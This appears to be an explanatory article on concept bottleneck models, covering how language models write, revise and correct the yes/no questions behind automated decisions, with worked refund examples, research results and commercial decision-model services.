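# Language-Model Oversight of Automated Decision Systems: Reliability and Auditing

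## Decision systems made of questions, and how they are corrected

A question-based decision system is a program that judges a case by answering a fixed list of plain-language questions about it and then applying a rule to the answers. For example, a program might grade knee arthritis using the answers to questions such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur and whether the joint space is narrow. Machine-learning researchers call the questions "concepts" and the program a concept bottleneck model, because information about the case can affect the decision only through the answers. The design is attractive because a person can often trace a wrong decision to a wrong answer and correct that answer.

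For most of the design's history, that person was meant to be an expert, such as a radiologist. But expert time is expensive, and *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) notes that practitioners often use automated pipelines instead. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write the questions, revise them and correct the answers. The system's overseer is whoever does the checking, whether a person or a language model.

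Suppose a shop decides refund claims with a system of four yes/no questions. Each yes adds points to the claim or subtracts them, and the shop pays if the total is 3 or more. A customer writes that her new kettle has a cracked base, mentions that she dropped the lid while unpacking it, and attaches a photograph.

| Question | Points for a yes | Probability of yes | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
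| Did the customer claim within 30 days of delivery? | +2 | 0.98 | yes | +2 |
| Does the photograph show damage? | +3 | 0.95 | yes | +3 |
| Did the customer cause the damage? | −4 | 0.70 | yes | −4 |
| Has the customer had more than two refunds this year? | −1 | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The total is 1, so the shop refuses. But the answer about who caused the damage is wrong, because the customer dropped the lid but the crack is in the base. An overseer who reads the message changes that answer to no, which restores the four points and raises the total to 5, so the shop pays. The other answers and the points assigned to each question stay the same.

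Most corrections would not have had this effect. If the mistake had been in the refund history, correcting it would have lowered the total from 1 to 0, and the shop would still have refused. With the other answers unchanged, only a different answer about the cause of the damage could turn the refusal into a payment, so an overseer with time to check one answer should check that one.

### The general form

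The notation of Skirzyński and colleagues covers the kettle case and many others. In it, *x* is everything the system receives about a case (here the message, the photograph and the order record) and *y* is the right decision. The answerer, *g*, takes *x* and returns the probability that the answer is yes for each of *m* questions. The decision rule, *h*, turns the answers into a decision. Without an overseer, the decision is *h*(*g*(*x*)). An overseer adds a step, *t*, which uses the answers and the case to replace some of the answers, so the decision becomes *h*(*t*(*g*(*x*), *x*)). This replacement is answer correction, which papers call an intervention. The correction budget, *b*, is the largest number of answers the overseer may replace in one case, and a budget of one was enough for the kettle.

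A rule can use yes-or-no answers, as the shop's does, or the probabilities themselves. A rule that used probabilities would have given the kettle a score of 2 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.95 − 4 × 0.70 − 1 × 0.05 = 1.96 before the correction and 4.76 after it. Both kinds of rule lead to the same decisions here, but a probability can carry information about the outcome that a yes-or-no answer lacks, which researchers call leakage.

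The gain in accuracy from correction is

Δ = P(*h*(*t*(*g*(*x*), *x*)) = *y*) − P(*h*(*g*(*x*)) = *y*),

that is, the share of cases the system decides rightly with the corrections, minus the share it decides rightly without them. This is a net figure. If the shop's system decides 84 claims in 100 rightly, and the overseer's corrections rescue nine of the wrong decisions and spoil three of the right ones, the gain is six points. It follows that an overseer can be right about most answers and still have a gain of zero, or a negative one, if the few mistakes land on answers that settle the decision.

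Measuring the gain from corrections accurately requires knowing the right answer to every question, which real data seldom provide. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore made up a task using pictures of fictional robots, which belong to one of two types under a rule the researchers set based on body parts. With the seven questions that determine the type, the system alone classified 84.5% of robots correctly. Correcting at most one answer per robot, always to the true value, raised accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting every uncertain answer raised it to 92.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first correction because the procedure began with the answers most likely to change the decision.

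An ordinary neural network that predicted the type directly from the picture reached 88% on the same task. The corrected system therefore did about seven and a half points better than the uncorrected one, but only about four points better than the ordinary network. Which comparison matters depends on the use. In what Skirzyński and colleagues call decision support, an expert makes the final decision and could have consulted the ordinary network instead, so the corrected system is useful to her only if it beats that network. In automation, the system decides routine cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a person, so the relevant measure is the work it saves minus the time spent on corrections.

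A person can also change an answer by editing the input, for example by enhancing the faint dots in a photograph of a skin lesion until the answerer detects them. Skirzyński and colleagues call this "manipulation" and use "confirmation" for replacing the answer directly. Confirmation is much simpler to hand to a language model, which needs only the case and the question.

### What an overseer can change

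Answer correction affects only the current case. If another customer mentions a dropped lid tomorrow, the answerer may well return 0.70 again, and the overseer will have to catch the error again.

Question revision, which means adding, dropping or rewording a question, affects all future cases. The shop might reword its question about the damage to "Does the customer say that she caused the damage she is claiming for?", and the confusion over lids might never recur. Revision can also fix mistakes that answer correction cannot. If the shop gives no refunds on clearance stock but none of its questions covers clearance, the system can answer all four questions correctly and still pay a claim that it should refuse. The overseer has no wrong answer to correct. The system needs another question, and that question needs its own points, so changing the list usually means changing the rule too.

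The overseer can also change the decision rule directly. If the penalty for causing the damage is cut from four points to one, the kettle claim scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 and the shop pays it, even though the wrong answer has not been corrected. But the customer who really did drop her kettle now scores 4 as well, so the shop pays her too. Changing the rule can fix one decision by giving too little weight to something that should count.

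The same thing happened, less obviously, in the robot experiments. One question was whether the robot had knees, and the answerer did no better than chance on it. Skirzyński and colleagues constrained the rule to give this question no weight, as a practitioner might well do with a question the system cannot answer. In training, the constrained rule was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.0% for the unconstrained rule, a loss small enough to pass an ordinary accuracy check. On new robots, the constrained rule was more accurate when no answers were corrected. But knees were relevant to the robot's type, and the question about them needed correcting most often. Because that question had no weight, correcting its answer could not change the decision. Correcting every answer raised accuracy by only one or two points under the constrained rule, compared with about eight under the unconstrained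 rule. Someone who tunes the rule only on uncorrected accuracy can therefore remove most of the benefit of an overseer's corrections while seeing only an improvement.

### What expert correction was for

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) traces the separation of answers from rule to two systems from 2009, one for recognising faces and one for identifying animals. Neural networks without the intermediate step of answering questions soon overtook both in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show that a modern network could include this step, the bottleneck, and stay competitive. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per question, and trained each unit to match answers that people had supplied.

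They tested this on 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis, using ten clinical questions, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 questions about features such as wings and beaks. On the knee data, the best bottleneck versions had a slightly smaller error than the standard network. They did worse on the bird photographs, where the best version named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

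Koh and colleagues had a radiologist in mind as the user. If she notices that the system has recorded an image artifact as a bone spur, she can correct that answer, and the grade changes with it. She can also test whether the system would still have graded the arthritis as severe if the joint space had been of normal width. They thought this most valuable in high-stakes work such as medicine, and wherever people find the questions easier than the decision itself, as when someone can tell the colour of a bird's wing but not its exact species. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the wider field, describes the approach as a step away from explaining networks after they have been trained. When Koh and colleagues tried to read the ten clinical answers out of a standard network after training, the answers were less accurate than their own system's. Even accurate readings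 would not have let the radiologist change one answer and see the grade respond.

Koh and colleagues tested this without a radiologist. They used what they called an oracle, which replaced the system's answers with the true ones from the dataset, in a fixed order. With two of the ten answers corrected, the typical error in the knee grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Because most of the recorded answers came from a single radiologist, they saw a hint that one radiologist working with the system might outperform either alone, but they added that only careful studies with people could establish it. They described the bird results as optimistic, since the experiment assumed experts who never misidentify a feature. The experiments established the value of correct answers, but not how often a real overseer would supply them.

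Correcting the answers can make the grade worse if the rule that produces the grade was fitted to something other than correct answers. Koh and colleagues found that a rule fitted to the true answers did slightly worse than other rules when nobody intervened, but better once all ten answers were correct. Rules fitted to the answerer's own output, including its errors, showed the opposite pattern. In one version, where training had given the grade much more weight than the answers, substituting the true answers made the grade slightly worse.

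Such systems were rare mostly because labels were expensive. Someone had to answer every question for every training example, so a list of *m* questions multiplied the labelling cost by *m*. Researchers relied on the few datasets that already had the answers. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used the same collection of bird photographs, so much of what the field knows about correction comes from that collection.

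### Decision models

A language model can answer questions it wasn't trained on, which removes most of that cost. In autumn 2026, two companies began selling language models built for this purpose. These decision models answer a question by choosing from a fixed set of answers and giving a probability, and they write no text.

TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, released the first of them, Jev, in early access on 15 September, according to *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. A developer sends Jev a document or record with a list of questions, and Jev returns numbers. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the three kinds of question it takes. For a yes/no question, the developer writes a statement, and Jev returns the probability that it is true. For a choice question, the developer supplies a set of options, and Jev returns a probability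 for each. For a score question, the developer describes the levels of a scale, and Jev returns a number along that scale. TypeSafe calls this category "System One models"; Willison preferred "decision models".

OpenAI followed within weeks with its Decisions API (an interface through which one program calls another), which its *Changelog* dates to 6 October in beta and 22 October in general release. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's cheaper models. *Decisions*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists the same three uses: checking conditions, selecting from fixed options and scoring against a rubric. Willison (2026), in *Release*, found the two services very similar in conception, with the main difference that OpenAI's also accepted images. Jev cost 4.2 cents per million input tokens (fragments of words) and OpenAI's model cost 10 cents. Neither company charged for output.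 A single request to OpenAI's service can now hold 400 questions, twice as many as in the beta, and at those prices developers have little reason to limit how many they ask.

The typical uses are small decisions that a program has to make repeatedly. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) gives classifying an input, routing a request and choosing the next action as examples. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which relays the company's news, quotes two early customers. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses the service to help score the risk of commands that AI agents generate. Box, which stores business documents, uses it to classify them and choose where they go next, and sends the less confident cases to human reviewers. Box reported that on 30 insurance certificates the service chose the route about five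 times faster than OpenAI's general-purpose interface and just as accurately. That sample is large enough to show the difference in speed, but too small to rule out a fair difference in accuracy.

A less routine use is screening job applicants. Willison, writing in the week after Jev appeared, hoped that nobody would use it to rank them, because a bare number could conceal all sorts of bias. The recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill does something close to that. AI Engineer reports that it uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the top 2,000 to another model for a closer look. The company had tested the change on past data from 150 roles. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for the Google model it replaced, a difference within chance, while the token cost fell by 88%. This is a sensible test for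 a business to run, but it uses the managers' choices as the standard, so it could not reveal a bias that Jev and the managers share.

Willison's broader complaint was that decision models are even more opaque than ordinary language models. A chatbot can at least generate reasons, however unreliable, whereas Jev marks a message as spam without indicating why. The problem is most serious when the developer asks for the whole verdict at once. If a decision model returned 0.35 for the single question "Should the shop pay this claim?", an overseer would have nothing to check that number against. If the developer asked four narrower questions instead, nobody could see why the model returned 0.70 for the one about the damage, but anyone could compare that answer with the customer's message.

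In a refund system described by TypeSafe's Allie Laabs and summarised by AI Engineer, Jev estimates whether the customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary program code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that a system of this kind is a concept bottleneck model, as studied in the older research. The developer's questions are the concepts, the decision model is the answerer *g*, and the code that maps answers to an action is the decision rule *h*. Answer correction, the budget and the gain therefore apply unchanged, and the list may likewise be missing a needed question.

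A system built on Jev has the same structure as the research systems, but their error rates should not be assumed to apply to it. Koh and colleagues trained the answerer on the specific questions it would face and fitted the rule to data. A developer who uses Jev may write the rule by hand in an afternoon and rely on answers from a model that the vendor trained for general use. Skirzyński and colleagues ran their main experiments with image networks as answerers, not with either of the commercial services. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Jev is wrong, though they are a better guide to when correcting a wrong answer helps.

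Because the answers take so little effort to produce, most of the remaining work is in checking them, and there are three views about who should do it. The first is that a language model should write the questions, reword the ones that fail, and correct answers in every case, at a scale no panel of experts could match. The second is that human experts should make the corrections, because an overseer is useful only for what it knows that the system does not. The third is that the work should be divided by confidence, with machines handling the high-confidence answers and people handling the rest. Much of the disagreement is about facts. If a language model's mistakes fall on the same answers that the system already gets wrong, automatic correction will repair little, however accurate the model is on average. Dividing the work makes sense only if the stated probabilities are well calibrated,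 meaning that answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time. When a language model has written the questions, correcting the answers may not improve the decisions at all, which would be a problem for all three views.

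## The case for letting a language model write and revise the questions

Correcting answers cannot make up for a missing question, like the one about clearance stock that the refund shop needed. Finding the missing question takes someone who knows the business and has time to study past decisions, and such people are scarce. There is also no limit to the possible questions. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital. A team could ask whether a patient smokes, whether she has quit, or whether she uses any addictive substance, and each question would divide the patients a little differently.

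A language model can write such questions far faster than a panel of experts. Many of them will be irrelevant or badly worded, but a question does no harm until the system uses it. If the system accepts only questions that improve predictions on past cases the model did not use to write them, bad questions take some computing time to test but are then rejected, and the occasional good one is kept. With a strict test, a mediocre model could therefore produce a better set of questions than an expert who writes twenty sensible ones but misses other useful ones. This argument depends on the test, and some of the methods in use do not test questions against outcomes at all.

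### A list written once

Researchers first had a language model write the whole list in one go, before training. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) did this for image classification with a system called LaBo. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to describe each category, collected 500 sentences per category, and had a second model cut the sentences into short descriptions. They then used a scoring formula to pick the same number of descriptions for every category. The formula favoured descriptions that fitted the images of only a few categories, and sets that covered most of what GPT-3 had written. CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, provided the answers, and a weighted sum of its scores decided the category.

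With one training image per category, LaBo correctly classified an average of 63.4% of test images across 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a standard classifier that used image features directly. With all the training images, the standard classifier did better, averaging 87.4% to LaBo's 85.7%. GPT-3's general knowledge of birds, aircraft and skin tumours helped most when there were few training images.

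*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a similar procedure with simpler filters. The filters delete any description longer than 30 characters, any that nearly duplicates another, and any that CLIP does not detect strongly in the training images. One-off lists are still in use. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its prompts and filtering strategy from the 2023 paper.

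In all these systems, the language model writes descriptions from the names of the categories and gets no feedback on how those descriptions performed. The names can mislead it. When asked about the flower called bird of paradise, GPT-3 wrote about birds, and Yang and colleagues had to adjust the prompt. The systems also had no principled way to choose how many descriptions to use. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* that for the same 200 bird species, LaBo used 10,000 descriptions and a rival method used 32.

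They also found that a list of 512 random words could support accurate classification, probably because of leakage. CLIP returns graded scores, and several hundred of them describe an image in some detail, whatever the words mean. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asked whether a bird has a grey breast would enter 0 if it does not, but a system with graded scores might enter 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, and the rule can use the difference. A test of accuracy can remove a bad question only if the question lowers accuracy, and on a long list of graded scores it may not.

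### How BC-LLM proposes and tests a question

The method of Feng and colleagues, BC-LLM, keeps the list short, usually at around five questions, and takes answers that are nearly always a plain yes or no. It replaces the questions one at a time and tests each replacement. The decision rule is a logistic regression,

P(*y* = 1 | *x*) = σ(*θ*₀ + *θ*₁*g*₁(*x*) + … + *θ*ₘ*g*ₘ(*x*)),

where *g*ₖ(*x*) is the answer to question *k* in case *x* (1 for yes, 0 for no), *θ*ₖ is the weight of that question, and σ is a function that turns any total into a probability between 0 and 1. The refund shop's table of points has nearly the same form, except that the shop chose the points by hand.

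Before the first round, the language model reads every training case and notes short phrases that describe it, such as "diabetes" for a patient or "red head" for a bird. A statistical model finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into a first list of questions. Each round has four steps.

1. The program drops one question and picks half of the training cases at random. On that half, it fits a model that predicts the outcome from the remaining questions and the phrases together. The phrases with the largest weights point to what the remaining questions miss.
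2. The language model reads those phrases and proposes about ten replacement questions, each with a probability. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
3. The language model answers the proposed questions for every training case.
4. The program compares the old list with a list that contains one of the candidates, using the other half of the cases, and either makes the replacement or keeps the old question.

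If the shop ran this on 1,000 old claims, the program might drop the question about previous refunds and find that "clearance" was the strongest remaining phrase. The language model might then propose "Was the item sold as clearance stock?" The prompt that Feng and colleagues wrote for the second step forbids common failures, such as joining two unrelated conditions in one question (stomach pain and being female, for example) or asking a question whose answer is almost always yes.

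The test in the fourth step comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical technique that wanders among possible lists and spends more of its time on those that fit the data better. Call the current list *c* and the list with the candidate *c*′. Let *S* be the half of the cases behind the proposal and *R* the rest. The program accepts the candidate with probability

α = min{1, P(*y*_R | *y*_S, *c*′) / P(*y*_R | *y*_S, *c*)}.

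Each P is the probability that a list, with weights learned from the outcomes in *S*, assigns to the outcomes that occurred in *R*. Because these probabilities are tiny, programs work with their logarithms. Suppose the 500 claims in *R* have a log-likelihood of −240 under the current list and −242 under the candidate. The ratio is e⁻², so the program accepts the candidate with probability of about 0.14. It would always accept a candidate that scored −238 and would accept one at −250 about once in 22,000 tries.

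The program sometimes deliberately accepts a slightly worse question so that the search doesn't stop at the first decent list. A gap of 2 over 500 claims is 0.004 per claim, which could easily be luck. If the same gap per claim held over 5,000 claims, the total would be 20, and the probability of accepting the worse question would fall to about two in a billion. The test therefore becomes stricter automatically as data accumulate.

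### Why the model sees half of the data

A program could instead show the language model no data, or all of it. To see what would go wrong, it helps to have the general form of the acceptance probability, which also allows for how often the model proposes each question:

α = min{1, [P(*c*′ | *y*) × *Q*(*c*)] / [P(*c* | *y*) × *Q*(*c*′)]}.

Here *Q*(*c*′) is the probability that the model proposes the candidate, and *Q*(*c*) is the probability that it would propose the question now on the list. Without this adjustment, a question could be favored just because the model proposes it often. By Bayes' rule, P(*c* | *y*) is proportional to the product of the list's prior plausibility, its fit to *S*, and its fit to *R*.

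If the model proposes questions without seeing the data, *Q* contains only the prior plausibility, which cancels, and the ratio compares how well the two lists fit all of the outcomes. The test is sound, but the search is slow. The model will propose many plausible questions that are irrelevant to this hospital's patients or this shop's customers, and it has to answer each one for every case before the program can reject it.

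If the model sees all the data and reasons perfectly, *Q* already contains the prior plausibility and both fits. Everything cancels, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the program accepts every proposal. This would be harmless for a perfect reasoner, because its proposals would already have the right frequencies. But Feng and colleagues cite evidence that language models only approximate such reasoning, and that the approximation breaks down as the data grow. If the model used all the data to make its proposals, no data would be left to catch its errors.

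With half the data, *Q* contains the prior plausibility and the fit to *S*. These cancel, leaving the fit to *R* as the test, which gives the simpler formula above. The cancellation still assumes that the model's proposals are consistent with some set of prior beliefs, which Feng and colleagues expect to be only roughly true. The working version also draws one candidate from the batch of ten, using the probabilities the model attached to them. One half was chosen for practical reasons. With a smaller share, the proposals became more varied but less relevant, and with a larger share, they tended to fit the sample at hand and generalise less well.

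The cases in *R* are held out for only one round. The next round draws a new half, so a claim that tested one proposal may help inspire the next, and over many rounds a list can adapt to the whole training set. An unbiased estimate of accuracy needs further cases that the procedure never uses, and Feng and colleagues set such cases aside in their experiments. *SCALE* (2026), which has a language model propose concepts for a smaller model to learn, also explicitly excludes its final test cases from proposing, training and accepting concepts.

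The short list also requires fewer queries. With five questions and five passes through the list, BC-LLM makes about 25 rounds of queries per case. A system that starts from a fixed pool has to answer every question in the pool for every case, and Feng and colleagues note that such pools usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that the share of time the search spends on the best list tends to one as the number of cases grows, even if the language model has bad prior beliefs or its proposals are not consistent with any set of prior beliefs. The best list is the one that gives the outcomes the highest expected log-likelihood when its weights are optimal. It need not be a true account of how the outcomes arise.

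The proof assumes that the outcome is yes or no and that the cases are independent draws from one population. It also assumes that one list of questions beats all others by a fixed margin, and that the number of different questions the model might propose does not grow too fast with the number of cases. The most demanding assumption is that, whatever questions are already on the list, the model has at least some fixed chance of proposing a question that belongs to the best list and is the best available addition. The data can rule out questions the model proposes, but a question it would never propose, such as one about clearance stock, will not be added however many refund claims there are.

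The guarantee also applies only in the limit of infinite data, with a search that has run long enough to settle. It gives no figure for how close the procedure comes with 1,000 patients, and the experiments used only five passes, whereas samplers of this kind usually draw thousands of lists. The theorem also doesn't address whether the model's answers are correct. If the model consistently misreads a phrase in medical notes, and the misreadings happen to track the outcome, the procedure will keep the question and its wrong answers.

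### Results on photographs, notes and hospital records

For images, Feng and colleagues used the familiar collection of bird photographs, split into 37 tasks, each of which was to tell apart the species within one family. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed and answered the questions. The researchers did not tell it that the labels were species. The systems' average scores were as follows.

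| System | Accuracy (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0 | 61–75 |
| Ordinary neural network, last layer retrained | 66.4 | 61–72 |
| 312 features chosen and recorded by people | 65.8 | 59–73 |
| Questions written once from the predictive phrases | 64.0 | 57–71 |
| 370 ready-made descriptions from a label-free list | 55.5 | 49–62 |
| Questions added from a few misclassified cases | 53.8 | 46–61 |

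The intervals are too wide to rank the top four, but the figures suggest that a model given no information about what it was predicting wrote questions about as useful as the features people had recorded, and that the ready-made list was much worse. With another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, BC-LLM scored 66.5%. Readable questions can also help a person spot a case that does not belong. When the researchers showed the system a dog in rainbow-coloured wings and asked whether the image showed vibrant feathers, the language model returned 0.5 and explained that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers.

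With real data, researchers rarely know which questions are the right ones. To test BC-LLM on text where the right questions were known, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and generated artificial outcomes from five questions about the patient's social history: whether the note mentioned alcohol, smoking or recreational drugs, and whether it implied that the patient was unemployed or retired. They trained BC-LLM on between 100 and 800 notes and tested it on another 500. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a system that was given the five true questions from the start, and its lists came closer to the true questions as the number of notes increased. It could not settle on one wording for the smoking question because several versions got almost identical answers. The experiment is a fair test of the search, but an easy test of whether a short list of questions can predict an outcome,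 because the outcomes were generated from such a list.

The third experiment took place at a hospital whose data science team already had a model that predicted heart failure patients' risk of readmission from laboratory results and other charted measurements. BC-LLM added four questions about the written notes, which it learned from 1,000 patients, and the researchers tested the expanded model on 500 others. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to one who was not. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64 with BC-LLM's questions, while questions written once scored 0.59, as did questions added from misclassified cases. The gain is modest and uncertain, because the interval around BC-LLM's score runs from 0.58 to 0.70 and so includes the original model's 0.60.

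Four clinicians then rated each question's relevance to readmission from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They did not know which method had produced which question, and the researchers had reworded the original model's measurements as questions so they would not stand out. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, while those from the other automatic methods and the original model's top features averaged 2.1 or less. After learning the sources, the clinicians remarked that substance dependence appears often in the notes but seldom in the tabular records, and that some questions suggested steps the hospital could take, such as making sure follow-up appointments were scheduled.

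This is favourable evidence from people qualified to judge, but there were only four of them, and they rated relevance, not effects on decisions or patients' health. The study shows that BC-LLM improved on other automatic lists and on the hospital's existing features. It did not include a list written by clinicians, so it is unclear whether a cardiologist would have done better. It also tested the system without an overseer's corrections.

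### Revising questions from mistakes

BC-LLM gives the language model a summary of half the data. Other methods show it where the current list of questions is failing. The methods differ most in what they do with the model's proposals.

*Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ESCHER, which starts from a one-off list and uses CLIP's scores to find pairs of categories that the system confuses, such as two similar birds. Finding these pairs requires no labels, because similar scores are enough to identify them. The language model receives a pair, with a history of its earlier suggestions and how the confusion changed, and writes new descriptions to separate the two. In the main experiment, ESCHER handled up to 50 pairs per round for 60 rounds.

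ESCHER adds every proposed description to its list and then refits the rule, which may give a useless description little weight. It uses the confusion scores to guide the next round of writing. Sehgal and colleagues removed parts of this feedback to test how much it contributes.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds | 100 everyday categories | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original one-off list | 63.3 | 84.5 | 86.8 |
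| Longer one-off list | 66.1 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| Random scores, no history | 82.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| CLIP's scores, no history | 81.6 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Full ESCHER | 83.2 | 89.6 | 93.8 |

Asking for more descriptions helped little. On the birds, however, nearly all of the gain remained when the researchers replaced CLIP's scores with random numbers and removed the history. The gain there seems to have come from asking the model to tell two particular species apart, whichever two they were. Without the history, CLIP's scores did no better than random ones in any of the three columns. On the cars and the everyday categories, the feedback helped only when the model could also see its earlier attempts.

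The 20-point gain on the birds is also partly due to a weak starting point. With a smaller vision model and a different language model, the same baseline method scored 70.9%, and ESCHER raised that to 77.2%. With only 8 or 16 labelled images per category, ESCHER changed the score by at most about a point, up or down.

Jiang and colleagues let the language model remove descriptions as well as add them. Their program drops a description if it never counts towards any category or duplicates the pattern of another. It prompts the model for new ones when no description identifies a category or when two categories share a set, and stops when every category has a distinct set. On a dataset of ten everyday categories, this took four rounds and left nine descriptions. Revising the initial list raised accuracy by about two points on two datasets and left it unchanged on a third.

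The second check is factual. GPT-4o, which writes the descriptions, also judges whether each one could apply to each category, and the program stops a description from supporting a category it cannot apply to. Removing this check raised accuracy on the 100 everyday categories slightly, from 74.6% to 77.0%, but lowered an interpretability score from 79.3% to 39.6%. The score measures whether the descriptions behind a category are true of it and are enough to distinguish it from similar categories. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. A procedure that considered only accuracy would therefore have dropped the check, even though the system's reasons were much less believable without it. GPT-4-turbo judged interpretability, and it comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so the two may share some errors.

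*From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) describes a method that accepts a language model's revisions only if they improve predictions. The language model rates customer-service dialogues on named scales from 0 to 4, such as how complete the identity check is, and a logistic regression uses the ratings to predict what the customer wants. The language model then receives the regression's errors and may add, merge, drop or redefine scales. The program accepts the new set if the prediction loss on a separate group of dialogues falls by at least 0.01.

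That group had only 30 dialogues, so a change in the loss on a single dialogue could meet the threshold. In the one round that Wang ran, the loss fell by much more, from 1.63 to 0.72 with one revision and to 0.76 with another. A fixed priority rule in the program then selected the second revision, despite its higher loss. On 54 test dialogues, the revised scales identified 87% of the customers' intentions, compared with 67% for a method based on word frequencies. This comparison tests the whole method, so it does not isolate the effect of the revision.

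*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses no outcome data. A language model describes 20 situations that would lead to a given decision and condenses them into yes/no factors. It then checks that each factor favours one decision over the other and that together the factors cover everything relevant in the case. To produce the decision rule, the model rates up to 256 combinations of factors on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a statistical procedure estimates the number each phrase stands for and the weight of each factor. The finished rule is a readable record of the model's judgements about loans or share prices, which may be wrong.

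Those beliefs are useful. Across five benchmarks, IDEA with the open model Qwen-3-32B made the right decision 78.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the same model asked directly. But when a model checks its own list of factors, it cannot catch omissions caused by gaps in its knowledge. Three credit analysts independently listed the factors in a loan decision and named nine. IDEA listed seven, six of which matched. He and colleagues report an overlap of 85.7%, which is the share of IDEA's factors that the analysts also listed, but IDEA found only two thirds of the analysts' factors. It missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of the guarantor. Adding these three raised accuracy by 2.3 points. In a case about a technology share, the factors passed the self-check and IDEA gave an 81% chance of a rise, but the price fell. The warning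 signs were in options market data that the model could not access.

BC-LLM could have found some of those missing factors if the records contained phrases pointing to them. A test on outcomes thus supports the claim that bad proposals do little harm, but only for methods that use one. Other methods' questions may still be good, as IDEA's mostly were, but someone has to check them another way.

### Questions that predict but should not count

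A test on outcomes measures only whether a question helps to predict what the records contain, so it cannot detect bias in the records themselves. Suppose the shop's staff used to refuse more claims from one part of town for no good reason, and the old claims record those refusals as the right decisions. A question about the customer's district would then improve the held-out likelihood, and BC-LLM would accept it. More data would make this more certain, and under the conditions of the convergence theorem, the search would settle on the list of questions that best reproduces the staff's biased decisions.

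The law may also forbid a question that predicts well. A likelihood ratio does not show whether a question is legal, or whether the factor it asks about causes the outcome. If patients without a scheduled follow-up appointment return to hospital more often, the missing appointment may be the cause, or it may be a sign of a chaotic discharge or of a patient who was hard to reach. The question predicts equally well in all three cases, but scheduling more appointments helps only in the first. Wang states that naming and defining a scale does not establish it as a cause.

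The best reply supporters of automation have is that the questions are few and in plain language. A person who could not inspect a neural network can read five questions and strike out the one about the district. Striking it out also works. When He and colleagues told Qwen-3-32B to ignore a factor, the factor lost between 6% and 41% of its influence, depending on the prompting method. In IDEA, they set the weights of the factor and its interactions to zero, and its direct influence on the decision disappeared. They also inspected the factors for 300 cases by hand and found none that looked biased, though they describe this as a limited audit.

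After a question is deleted, the remaining questions can still reveal the same information. For example, the question about district may be gone while the list still asks whether the parcel went to a collection point. If one part of town relies on collection points, the weight on that answer can bring back much of the old pattern. Noticing this takes knowledge of the town. The data will not help, because the collection-point question predicts well.

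*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), from the same three institutions as BC-LLM, describes a system that brings people back into this step. An AI agent searches clinical notes for yes/no questions that predict an outcome, and clinicians and other specialists review the results after each round. The reviewers directed the agent to whole categories of question it had missed and changed how specific its questions were. They also replaced the measure it was optimising with one closer to the clinical aim, and noticed where the data were biased or revealed the outcome. The first of these contributions addresses the theorem's assumption about which questions the model can propose, and the last two address problems that a test on the same data could not have resolved.

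Supporters of automation can accept human approval of the questions without giving up much. Approving a list of five questions is a small job done once per revision, and the language model still does the larger job of answering them for thousands of cases. But supporters must give up the idea that testing the questions against outcomes makes approval unnecessary. The reviewer has to know the field well enough to recognise a substitute for a forbidden question, and needs the authority to reject a question even if it improves the score.

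## The case for keeping human experts as the correctors

Correcting answers continues for as long as the system runs, so it takes much more of an expert's time than approving a list of questions. The argument for having experts do it anyway starts with what they know that is not in the records.

Suppose a supplier tells a clerk at the refund shop that the bases of one batch of kettles tend to crack. The customer's message does not mention the fault, and the news is too recent to have affected any past claim. The clerk will still correct the system's answer about who caused the damage. The correction step introduced earlier, *t*(*g*(*x*), *x*), uses only the system's answers and the case. Hers is *t*(*g*(*x*), *x*, *z*), where *z* is everything relevant she knows that is not in the case file. If *z* is empty, she reads the same file a language model would, but more slowly and at greater expense.

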